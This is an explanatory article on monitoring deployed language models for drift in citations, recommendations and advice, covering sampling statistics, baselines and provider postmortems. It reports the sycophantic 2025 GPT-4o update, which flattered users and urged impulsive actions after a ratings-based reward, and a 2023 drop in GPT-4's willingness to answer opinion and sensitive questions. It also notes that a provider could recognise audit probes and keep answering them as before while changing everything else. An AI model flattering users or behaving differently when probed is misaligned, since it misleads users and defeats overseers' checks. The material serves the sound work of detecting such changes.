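# Monitoring a deployed language model for changes in its citations, recommendations and advice

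## What a drift monitor compares, and why answers vary without any change

A drift monitor is a program that repeatedly asks a deployed language model the same questions and checks whether the answers still follow their earlier pattern. Businesses and private users rely on such models for product comparisons, summaries of web sources and first advice on health or money, and the company that runs a model can alter it at any time without telling anyone. Ordinary monitoring software won't catch this because it tracks response times, error rates and uptime, which can all stay normal while the model recommends a different product than it did last month. Drift monitoring is functionality monitoring, which checks that the system still works as intended. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller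 and colleagues (2026) distinguish functionality monitoring from operational monitoring, which checks that the service runs consistently.

A user might ask an assistant with web search, "Which accounting software should a firm with five employees buy?" The assistant might name three products, cite a review site and a trade magazine, and advise the owner to check the payroll rules with an accountant before switching. Three changes in that answer would be worth an alert. The assistant may begin to cite a new source, such as a vendor's own blog. It may add a new vendor to the list, perhaps in place of an old one. Or it may drop the advice about the accountant, which is the hardest change for a user to notice because nothing on the screen shows that the advice is missing.

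Output drift is a lasting change in the distribution of a deployed system's answers to the same questions, so a single odd answer is not evidence of it. If an assistant names a vendor in 70 of every 100 answers, the next answer has a 30% chance of omitting that vendor even if nothing has changed. A drift monitor therefore tracks prevalence, the fraction of sampled answers in which a source, a vendor or a piece of advice appears at least once. The difficulty is telling a real shift in prevalence from random variation between samples.

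### The parts behind one model name

Customers reach a hosted model through an endpoint, which is one address at which one provider serves one named model. The name suggests a single fixed thing. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that it is only a label for a service whose configuration comes together at the moment of each request, and whose parts the provider updates on its own schedule. Several of those parts could change the answer about accounting software:

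- The model weights are the numbers that training produced, and they determine how likely each possible continuation of a text is.
- The system prompt is a standing instruction that the provider or the business customer places ahead of every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. One added sentence there can favour a vendor or bar a source.
- Retrieval is the step that fetches documents, often from a web search index, and adds them to the model's input before it answers.
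- User memory consists of notes from a person's earlier conversations, so someone who once mentioned owning a Mac may get a different list.
- The serving hardware and software run the model, and a fault or a shortcut there can alter answers while the weights stay the same.
- The sampling settings govern how the system picks words from the probabilities that the model computes.

Ristea and Mavroudis also count misuse classifiers, safety filters and routing. Routing matters for monitor design because providers try out new versions on some users first and may serve different configurations by region or account type. Two people who ask the same question at the same time can therefore reach different systems, and a monitor that uses one account in one city covers only part of the service.

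The search index is hard to classify because it changes whenever websites do. If a review site closes down, the assistant stops citing it, even though no one at the provider has changed anything. This is still output drift by the definition above. Whether the provider or an outside website caused the drift matters only when someone has to decide whom to contact about it.

Providers offer some help in identifying which system produced a response. OpenAI sells dated snapshots of its models, which researchers commonly treat as frozen, and for some years its responses have included a "system fingerprint", a short code that identifies the backend configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names from one account, in blocks of 100 requests, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed. The four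 dated snapshots each returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints, and the undated name gpt-4.1 returned 223. The most common fingerprint for each model covered less than a fifth of its responses.

Ristea and Mavroudis counted codes and did not compare answers, and OpenAI has never documented exactly what makes a code change. Many of these configurations may well give practically the same advice. But the count does rule out raising an alert whenever the fingerprint changes, because that alert would go off all day. OpenAI has also marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer programming interface, so a monitor has to check the answers themselves.

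### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Engineers usually work with the logarithm of this probability, called the log probability. A token with probability 0.5 has a log probability of about −0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has about −4.6. The system then draws a token, using a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1 it uses the probabilities unchanged, at lower values it favours the most likely tokens more strongly, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one. At ordinary temperatures, answers to the same prompt vary by design.

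At temperature 0 a model no longer chooses its words at random, yet the same request can still produce different text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Thinking Machines ran one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics chip and got results identical to the last bit, which is evidence against the common explanation that answers vary because the chip's many cores finish in an unpredictable order.

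A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, whose size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The code adds up numbers in a different order for a small batch than for a large one, which changes the last decimals of the results. These differences usually don't affect the answer. But when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one the model picks, and two answers to the same prompt then diverge from that token onwards.

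Thinking Machines measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to a large open model, Qwen3-235B. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Thinking Machines also tested replacement code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. On a smaller model, the faster of two versions of this code took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26. Only the operator of the servers can install this fix, so everyone else has to accept the variation.

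In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) ran each prompt 20 or 30 times and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. At temperature 0 the ratio was 0.24 for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for the open model llama3.1-8b. At temperature 0.7 it was about 0.99 for both, so nearly every run gave a new text. A perfectly repeatable model would score 0.03 to 0.05, because it would give one distinct answer in 20 or 30 runs. A ratio of 0.09 therefore means two or three different texts per prompt, and 0.24 means five to seven. These figures are rough. Both models are small and old, the single author works for a company in the field, and the paper's release date for the Llama model is about a year off. Nicholson also reports running the Llama model locally with one request per batch, a setup that should produce no variation if Thinking Machines'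 account is right.

Temperature 0 does not remove the noise, and it is often a worse setting for a monitor than the settings real users get. Suppose that, where the answer names its first product, the model gives vendor A a probability of 0.90 and vendor B 0.10. At temperature 0, A comes first almost every time. If an update cuts A's probability to 0.55, A still comes first and the monitor detects no change. If the probability then slips to 0.49, B comes first in nearly every answer, and the monitor reports a sudden large change even though most of the shift happened earlier. Sampling at users' settings shows the shift as it happens but requires more answers.

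### The baseline, and what to count in it

A baseline is the recorded distribution of answers, sources or recommendations that the monitor compares later samples with. For the accounting question, the baseline might be that, over two weeks, vendor A appeared in 92% of answers, one review site in 60% and the advice to consult an accountant in 85%. *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business AWS, which also sells monitoring tools, recommends building the baseline from early production data over a representative period that includes busy and quiet hours and seasonal swings. Later data then go through control charts or change-point detection, two standard families of methods for detecting when measurements have left their usual range. The advice to cover busy and quiet hours suits language models particularly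 well because server load itself makes their answers vary.

It is better to compare a few facts from each answer with the baseline than to compare whole texts. Two answers can make the same recommendations in almost entirely different sentences, and a word-overlap score would count that as a change. The facts that matter are which domains the answer cites, which vendors it names and in what order, and whether it contains the warning. Simple code can extract links and product names. Warnings can be worded in many ways, so monitors often detect them with an AI judge, a language model that labels or grades another model's answers. If the judge's provider updates it, the labels can change even when the answers haven't, and the monitor will wrongly report drift in the deployed model. To guard against this, the monitor should store every raw answer so that one version of the judge can label the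 old and new samples together, and the judge should be checked against answers that people have labelled by hand.

Before anyone trusts an alert, the monitor should pass a null test, which compares two samples from the unchanged system. One way to get them is to send a single run of requests and separate the odd-numbered answers from the even-numbered ones. Any change the provider made during the run would affect both groups alike, so any difference between them is noise. If the monitor flags such pairs much more often than its stated false alarm rate (how often it reports a change when nothing has changed), its method is flawed.

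### Fixed probes or real traffic

A drift monitor can collect answers to compare over time by repeatedly sending fixed questions, called probes, or by sampling real users' conversations.

Probes hold the question constant, which matters because small changes in wording can make the answers vary more. When Nicholson swapped in synonyms or slightly rephrased the prompts, the ratio of distinct answers at temperature 0 rose from 0.24 to 0.57 for gpt-4o-mini and from 0.09 to 0.27 for llama3.1-8b. If a monitor's questions change from week to week, it will therefore be hard to tell whether the model has changed.

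Real traffic changes in this way. If half of the people asking about accounting software are freelancers, who get vendor A in 80% of their answers, and half are shop owners, who get it in 20%, vendor A appears in 50% of answers overall. If freelancers then make up 80% of those asking during tax season, vendor A's prevalence rises to 68%, even though the system has not changed. An analyst can correct for this by sorting the conversations into types and comparing answers within each type, but a person or model has to do the sorting, and people phrase things in ways that no list of types covers.

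Still, only traffic includes the answers people actually received, along with their memories, follow-up questions and odd phrasing. A probe set written in January may miss a fault that only affects long conversations or questions in Portuguese. But logs also contain private information. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners worry about how to review system logs without intruding on users, and they cite research describing a trade-off between privacy and detail. For most purposes, it makes sense to use probes to detect a change and traffic, where it is available, to find out how many users the change affected.

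### Telling a change from luck

The monitor compares the new sample with the baseline using a two-sample test, which judges whether two sets of observations could plausibly have come from the same source. The test yields a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing has changed. By convention, many monitors raise an alert when the p-value falls below 0.05. A p-value of 0.03 means that an unchanged system would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time, not that there is a 3% chance the system is unchanged.

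The permutation test is the easiest of these to follow, and it assumes very little. Suppose the monitor asked the accounting question four times last week and four times this week, and Vendor A appeared in all four of last week's answers and none of this week's. If the system has not changed, the labels "last week" and "this week" are arbitrary, and any four of the eight answers could equally well have been labeled "last week". There are 70 ways to choose four answers out of eight, and two of them put all four mentions of Vendor A in the same week. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03, and the monitor sends an alert.

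If vendor A had appeared in just one of this week's answers, 10 of the 70 arrangements would show a gap at least as wide, and the p-value would be 0.14. With three answers a week instead of four, there are only 20 arrangements, so even a complete reversal gives a p-value of 2/20, or 0.10, and this monitor could never raise an alert. With hundreds of answers, there are too many arrangements to list, so the computer shuffles the labels at random a few thousand times and counts how often the gap is at least as wide as the observed one. The same procedure works for any measure of difference, including the overlap between two lists of cited domains. It assumes that answers are interchangeable when nothing has changed, so if the sample covers 50 questions, the computer should shuffle labels only within each question. And if every answer from one hour uses the same cached search results, 40 answers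 from that hour carry much less information than 40 spread over two weeks.

The three-answer monitor had no power, power being the probability that a test detects a change of a given size. For a prevalence that moves from p₁ to p₂, a standard rule gives the number of answers needed in each period for 80% power at the 5% level:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the cut-off for a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 is the additional term for 80% power. The expression in square brackets is the random variation of the two samples. The formula divides by the square of the change, so detecting small changes requires much larger samples.

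| Prevalence before | Prevalence after | Answers needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 17 |
| 50% | 30% | 91 |
| 90% | 80% | 196 |
| 50% | 40% | 385 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 |
| 50% | 45% | 1,561 |

(The rule relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is crude for samples as small as 17.)

If a warning disappears from nearly half the answers, a monitor can detect the change within a couple of dozen requests. Detecting a vendor's drop from 50% to 45% of the answers to one question takes more than 1,500 answers before the change and as many after it. The required sample size also affects the detection delay, the time between a change and the alert. A monitor that asks the accounting question 20 times a day needs almost three weeks to gather 385 answers. A very long baseline has almost no random variation of its own, so the new sample can be about half the size.

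All this applies to a single test of a single quantity. A monitor that tests 100 vendors at the 5% level will produce about five false alarms per round, on average, even if the system has not changed, and daily testing makes them accumulate faster. Some statistically significant differences are also not worth following up. For example, the set of cited sources routinely changes from week to week, so it is more useful to compare any change with the normal rate of turnover.

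### Who can see what

The provider is best placed to monitor the model because its staff can inspect the weights, system prompts and retrieval logs, know what changed and when, and can read as much of the traffic as their privacy commitments allow. But they also have the least reason to publish what they find. Participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that companies lack incentives to report incidents and treat much of the relevant information as proprietary. A provider that supplies its model to other businesses also may not know how those businesses use it unless they tell it.

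A business customer that builds an assistant on a hosted model writes the system prompt, often runs its own retrieval, and holds its users' logs. It can keep the prompt and any retrieval it runs unchanged and send its probes again. If the answers still differ from the baseline, the cause is on the provider's side, although the customer cannot see whether it is new weights, new filters or new hardware.

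According to Ristea and Mavroudis, outside auditors, academics and journalists have only the outputs, whatever metadata the provider attaches, and public documentation. They can send probes but can rarely see users' traffic. If an endpoint returns log probabilities, a single response is enough to show, apart from small rounding noise, that a word's probability has dropped from 0.60 to 0.50. Establishing the same drop by counting sampled words would take about 385 answers per period. Unlike the provider's own staff, outsiders also face the risk that a provider that recognised the probes could tune the system to answer those as before and change everything else. Ristea and Mavroudis concede that no set of probes can defeat an opponent who has prepared for it, but they suggest making the probes look like normal use by varying accounts, locations and timing. They also propose that the provider's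 hardware sign each response with a cryptographic record of the configuration that produced it. This would prove that the configuration had changed, though not that the advice had, and it requires the provider's cooperation and a key-management infrastructure that AI services do not yet have.

Official rules give little guidance on method. Article 72 of the EU AI Act, whose amended text appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect, document and analyse performance data actively and systematically throughout a system's lifetime, under a written plan. It prescribes no drift test, sample size or threshold. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with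 a template for the plan. It also postpones the rules that define high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. Sources disagree on whether Article 72 binds anyone before then. According to slides the Council of the EU published on the draft, Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, has no effect until those rules apply, which would leave Article 72 with nothing to cover. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, lists the duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for systems under Section A of Annex I. The Council slides' reading seems more natural, and an assistant that recommends accounting software would probably fall outside the high-risk category under either. In the United States, the NIST report by Rao and colleagues imposes no duties. Its findings, drawn from three workshops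 and 87 papers, are mostly gaps: practitioners have no trusted standards for monitoring methods and no settled way to set a baseline or the deviation that should trigger a review, and they still struggle to detect drift at all.

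## Claude's serving faults and the GPT-4o update of 2025: changes the providers' checks missed

In 2025, both Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, released changes that made answers worse. The companies' own checks missed these problems, even though providers can see more of their systems than anyone else. User complaints helped reveal the problems at both companies, and each later published a detailed account of which checks failed and why.

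### Three faults in the servers behind Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes Claude's serving faults to infrastructure alone. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips and sells it through its own service, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced load between servers accidentally sent more short requests to those servers, and the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

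On 25 August a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips began to corrupt output. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so the answer to an English question could have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

Anthropic introduced a token-selection bug at almost the same time, on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates). Claude draws each token only from the most likely candidates, whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 0.99. The model runs across many chips, which makes sorting the candidates slow, so Anthropic used a faster method called approximate top-k to find the most likely ones. In December 2024 engineers had noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature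 0, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to steps that ran at different numerical precision and could rank different tokens first. In August they corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which exposed a separate bug in approximate top-k, which sometimes returned completely wrong candidates for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

A bug like this can change a recommendation while the weights stay the same. If the model has a 0.90 probability of naming vendor A first, and the serving code drops the most probable token, the answer will name another vendor. Because batch size varies with server load, the same question could get different advice at different hours. Anthropic's engineers found that the bug's appearance also depended on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were on.

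Before a release, Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and deployment to a small "canary" group of users. Anthropic says its evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In a coding task, for example, the model might write a faulty line and correct it after getting an error message. The benchmark would record a pass, but a user would notice that the assistant was slower and clumsier.

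The three faults overlapped from 26 August to 2 September and caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made them harder to diagnose. Opus 4.1 recovered on 28 August, and on 29 August the load-balancing change made Sonnet 4 worse. Negative reports spiked that day, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to a change that looked routine. Fixing one fault would not have ended the complaints, because the other two were still producing bad answers.

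Anthropic confirmed the faults publicly in stages. One early notice, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted, reported 56.5 hours of degraded quality in Opus 4.1 and attributed it to a rollout of the software that runs the model. On 9 September Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report on the company's status page, confirmed the routing error and a bug affecting Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of affected models.

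Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters, switched to an exact version of top-k that is slightly less efficient, and developed evaluations that distinguish working from broken implementations more reliably. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Testing in production matters most for the routing error, because a test sent directly to a correctly configured server never passes through the faulty router.

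### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it put pleasing users ahead of giving honest advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The evaluations OpenAI ran before releasing the update generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. The A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the old one, also looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI decided to rely on the evaluation and A/B results despite the testers' impressions. It had research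 projects on related problems, but none of its deployment evaluations measured sycophancy.

Those numbers were weaker evidence than they looked. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test also counted these ratings, so it partly measured what training had just pushed up, and a good result was to be expected whether or not the advice had improved. Fortune quoted a comment that a flattering answer probably wins a side-by-side comparison, but that users come to hate flattery when it is everywhere. OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

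Users complained almost immediately. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive agreed on 25 April with a user who had called the model "very yes-man like", and on 27 April wrote publicly that recent updates had made it too sycophantic. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the earlier version on 28 April. The rollback reached free users first and paying users on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

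| Change | Reached users | First complaints | Provider's confirmation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude routing error | 5 August 2025 | Early August | 9 September | Fix released 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
| Claude corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | Late August, mixed with the others | Early notice for Opus 4.1, full account 17 September | 2 September |
| Claude token-selection bug | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Late August, mixed with the others | 9 September, for Opus 3 on 12 September | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |
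| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24–25 April 2025 | By 25 April | 25 April in a reply, 27 April in a public post | 28–29 April |

Public confirmation took 35 days for the routing error and about one day for the GPT-4o update. Every user of the default model got the new GPT-4o, and its tone was obvious, so the reports agreed with one another. OpenAI missed the problem because nobody had measured the quality that changed. A set of probes could have measured it with little effort, provided someone had thought of the right question beforehand. Suppose a user announces a plan to quit a job and put all their savings into a weak business idea, and the old model objects in 60% of its answers. If the update had cut that to 30%, about 40 answers from each version would have been enough to detect the drop with 80% power.

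OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates.

### How an average hides a small group

Anthropic's routing error, at its original size, would have been hard to detect even with the right measurement. Suppose 80% of a model's answers pass some quality test, and a fault cuts the pass rate by 30 points on 2% of the traffic. The overall rate falls by the share of traffic affected multiplied by the loss, which is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points, from 80% to 79.4%. Detecting a drop that small takes far more test answers than detecting a 30-point drop.

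The table below applies the earlier rule for 80% power at the 5% level. The last column is for a monitor that can identify each answer's route and tests the affected route separately. Such a monitor needs 36 answers from that route in each period, and the table shows how much traffic it must sample to get them.

| Share of traffic affected | Fall in the average | Answers per period, all routes pooled | Answers per period, sorted by route |
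|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.24 points | about 437,000 | 4,500 |
| 2% | 0.6 points | about 70,000 | 1,800 |
| 16% | 4.8 points | about 1,180 | 225 |

The routing error actually affected 0.8% of requests at the start and 16% in its worst hour. The 30-point loss is invented, because Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were. A provider that can send probes directly to one group of servers needs only the 36 probes.

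Splitting the results into groups is still worthwhile, although running more tests raises the risk of false alarms. With 50 groups, lowering the threshold for each group from 5% to 0.1% limits false alarms to about one round in 20, but raises the number of answers needed per group from 36 to 78.

Outsiders cannot see which server handles a request, and Anthropic's "sticky" routing makes faults harder for them to detect. Once a request had reached the wrong server, its follow-ups were likely to go there too. Twenty probes in one conversation would therefore mostly have tested one server, so a monitor would have done better to open twenty conversations. Misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI, where a monitor would almost certainly have found nothing. Because each person sends many requests, a rare fault can still affect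 a large share of users. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message misrouted.

Splitting traffic by user setting can help trace a change to its cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a habit of putting goblins and gremlins into metaphors spread through several models. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, which did not look alarming at the time. After GPT-5.4, analysts split the traffic by the personality users had selected. The "Nerdy" setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which makes the word about 78 times as common there as elsewhere. This led OpenAI to a training reward that favoured such metaphors. The habit had also spread to answers without the setting, so removing the setting alone could not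 end it.

Splitting evaluations by hardware has also worked, though the problem it found was smaller. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, a report from the team behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Tibo (2025) says that evaluations on each type of hardware found slightly weaker performance on some older machines. A separate analysis of user retention gave this some support, and OpenAI removed the machines.

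A model's average score can rise while the answers that matter to a particular customer get worse. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 benchmark questions, repeating each question 50 times per model. They called a question reliably worse if its pass rate fell by at least 20 points and the difference survived a correction for multiple testing. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average on hard mathematics rose by 7.3 points, but 6% of the questions became reliably worse. On instruction following, the average rose by 1.9 points and 8.3% became reliably worse. Random variation is unlikely to explain these results, because when Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, the 95th percentile of apparent changes was zero. They studied announced upgrades using benchmark questions, but an average can hide losses in the same way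 when a model's everyday advice changes without announcement.

This problem is familiar to engineers of conventional software. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) says that targeting checks at the right slice of traffic is the most effective single way to shorten detection delays. But most of the teams in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) tracked aggregate measures of their models' predictions. The availability figures on OpenAI's status page, such as those beside *Elevated error rates for GPT 5.5 in Codex*, also combine all customer tiers, models and types of error.

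Splitting probe results by route has become more important because some providers now switch models on purpose. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, classifiers screen each prompt sent to Claude Fable 5, and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 may answer the flagged prompts. Anyone who pools the results could mistake a stricter classifier for a worse model.

### The postmortems of 2026

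The gaps of 2025 recurred the following spring, in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, again describes three overlapping changes:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April, after users said they preferred better answers.
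- On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had made earlier decisions. The repair came on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a system prompt instruction that limited the length of answers. Weeks of internal testing had found no loss, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

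Each change affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the reports from the usual complaints. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's use initially reproduced the problems. Many employees used builds of Claude Code that differed from the public one, and two unrelated internal experiments hid or complicated the session bug.

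The programming interface was unaffected, so a monitor that sent its probes there would have missed all three changes. For the same reason, the evaluations promised in 2025 could have worked perfectly on the model servers and still found nothing. A test of "the production system" has to cover the product people actually use, including its default settings, its system prompt (which also went wrong in Grok's 2025 incidents) and sessions that users resume after a break. Anthropic now promises to move in this direction by having more staff use the exact public build, running a broad suite of evaluations on every change to the system prompt, and releasing risky changes gradually.

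OpenAI had similar trouble. It first checked for goblins after users complained and a safety researcher encountered them. Xu and Wu report that in July 2026 OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the team had looked at average and median usage before launching GPT-5.6 Sol and missed cases where usage was much higher. Those figures measured how much people used the service rather than the quality of answers, but the mistake was again to look only at the middle of the distribution. Some repairs were quick. An Anthropic employee wrote in a Hacker News thread about an outside benchmark tracker that a Claude Code fault introduced on 26 January 2026 was gone two days later.

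### User complaints as a detector

In these cases complaints revealed faults that the official checks had missed, and there is some evidence that this is common. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 53% of 36 verifiable public AI incidents as silent, meaning that people discovered them only through an audit, a user complaint or a manual review. The figure is rough because the sample is small, one researcher assembled it, and it excludes failures that nobody noticed. Bajaj also counts the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software as an AI system, which stretches the term.

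Public complaints draw on an enormous sample, but their false alarm rate is unknown. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, and they covered far more situations than any probe set could. But some people complain every week, and a fault affecting 0.8% of requests to one model adds little to that. An increase in complaints can also be hard to explain. Complaints about Codex increased around the launch of a new model in September 2025, although the team saw nothing in its main product metrics. When the team investigated, it found several small faults, including one in under 0.25% of sessions that made the model switch languages mid-sentence, but no single large cause. People were also using Codex with more tools and were more often letting it summarise long conversations to free up space, which lowers accuracy, so part of the apparent decline may have come from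 a change in the traffic.

Complaints are much more useful when they include the details needed to sort them. OpenAI changed the feedback command in Codex so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that handled it, and began to sort through more than 100 issues a day. Users can also analyse their own records. Before Anthropic's 2026 postmortem, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching before editing towards editing straight away. InfoQ (2026) notes that the postmortem did not confirm all of her claims, though the symptoms she reported closely matched those it described.

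All of this works best for changes people can see. Thai words in an English answer and flattery in every reply are easy to notice, but people are unlikely to complain when a model stops giving a piece of advice, such as the suggestion to consult an accountant.

### The providers' case for limited monitoring

Anthropic gives privacy as one reason for its slow diagnosis in 2025. Its internal controls limit how and when engineers can look at conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protected users but also kept engineers from the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs. OpenAI argues instead that no company can predict every problem and that real use will always reveal some that evaluations miss. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had also said before the GPT-4o episode that researchers still lacked good methods for tracking and communicating subtle changes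 in behaviour at scale.

These points are fair, but they are weaker excuses than they seem. Privacy limits restrict diagnosis far more than detection. Probes contain no user data, and a provider can send them through every route and to every type of hardware it operates. A program can count unexpected Thai characters in live traffic without showing anyone a conversation, and OpenAI's goblin figures show that the company can measure word use across ChatGPT. The claim that no one can foresee every problem is stronger, but OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before the update and still had no release test for it.

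Faults that appear only in long, personal conversations are hard to detect because no probe resembles those conversations and counting words is too crude. An engineer may need to read what the user saw. Users of Claude Fable 5 must let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, but storing a conversation does not by itself give engineers permission to read it. Voluntary reports avoid this problem because the user chooses to share the conversation, which is one reason Anthropic keeps asking for them.

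## Fixed question sets: from the 2023 ChatGPT comparison to a calibrated test in 2026

Changes that users rarely report, such as missing advice, can still come to light if someone puts the same questions to a model at two dates and compares the answers. In mid-2023 many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse, and OpenAI denied having degraded it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, on eight tasks. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

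| Task | What they counted | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | Correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Opinion polls | Questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Sensitive questions | Questions answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Short programs | Code that ran as delivered and passed its tests | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia pages | Exact matches with the right answer | 1.2% | 37.8% |
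| US medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% |

GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction to GPT-4, and its accuracy on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's score on the medical exam dropped only slightly, but 12.2% of its answers changed, some for the better and some for the worse.

Chen and colleagues also measured how often an unchanged version gave different answers to the same questions. They put 1,506 multiple-choice questions from opinion polls to GPT-3.5, and 27% of its answers changed between March and June. When they ran the March version twice, 2.8% of the answers differed, as did 7.0% for the June version. Randomness therefore explains at most about a quarter of the change. This was an early null test, though it covered only one task and one model. The results also suggest that an update can change the amount of noise. An alarm set just above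 the March version's 2.8% would have gone off constantly on an unchanged June version.

### Lost ability or changed habits

The first version of the paper went viral as proof that GPT-4 had declined. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the paper showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. All 500 numbers in the original mathematics test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that, instead of really checking for divisors, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite".

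Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and the scores in the table come from that revised test. The fall is still large, but it fits the objection better than it appears to. About two thirds of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5, and Narayanan and Kapoor had left these easy cases out. A model that recognizes them and labels everything else prime gets every prime and two thirds of the composites right, for a score of about 84%, which matches the March version's. The June version labeled about 99% of the numbers composite, which gives a score of roughly 50% when half the numbers are prime. The match does not prove that the March version worked this way, and when Chen and colleagues read eight of its worked answers, they judged the logic mostly sound.

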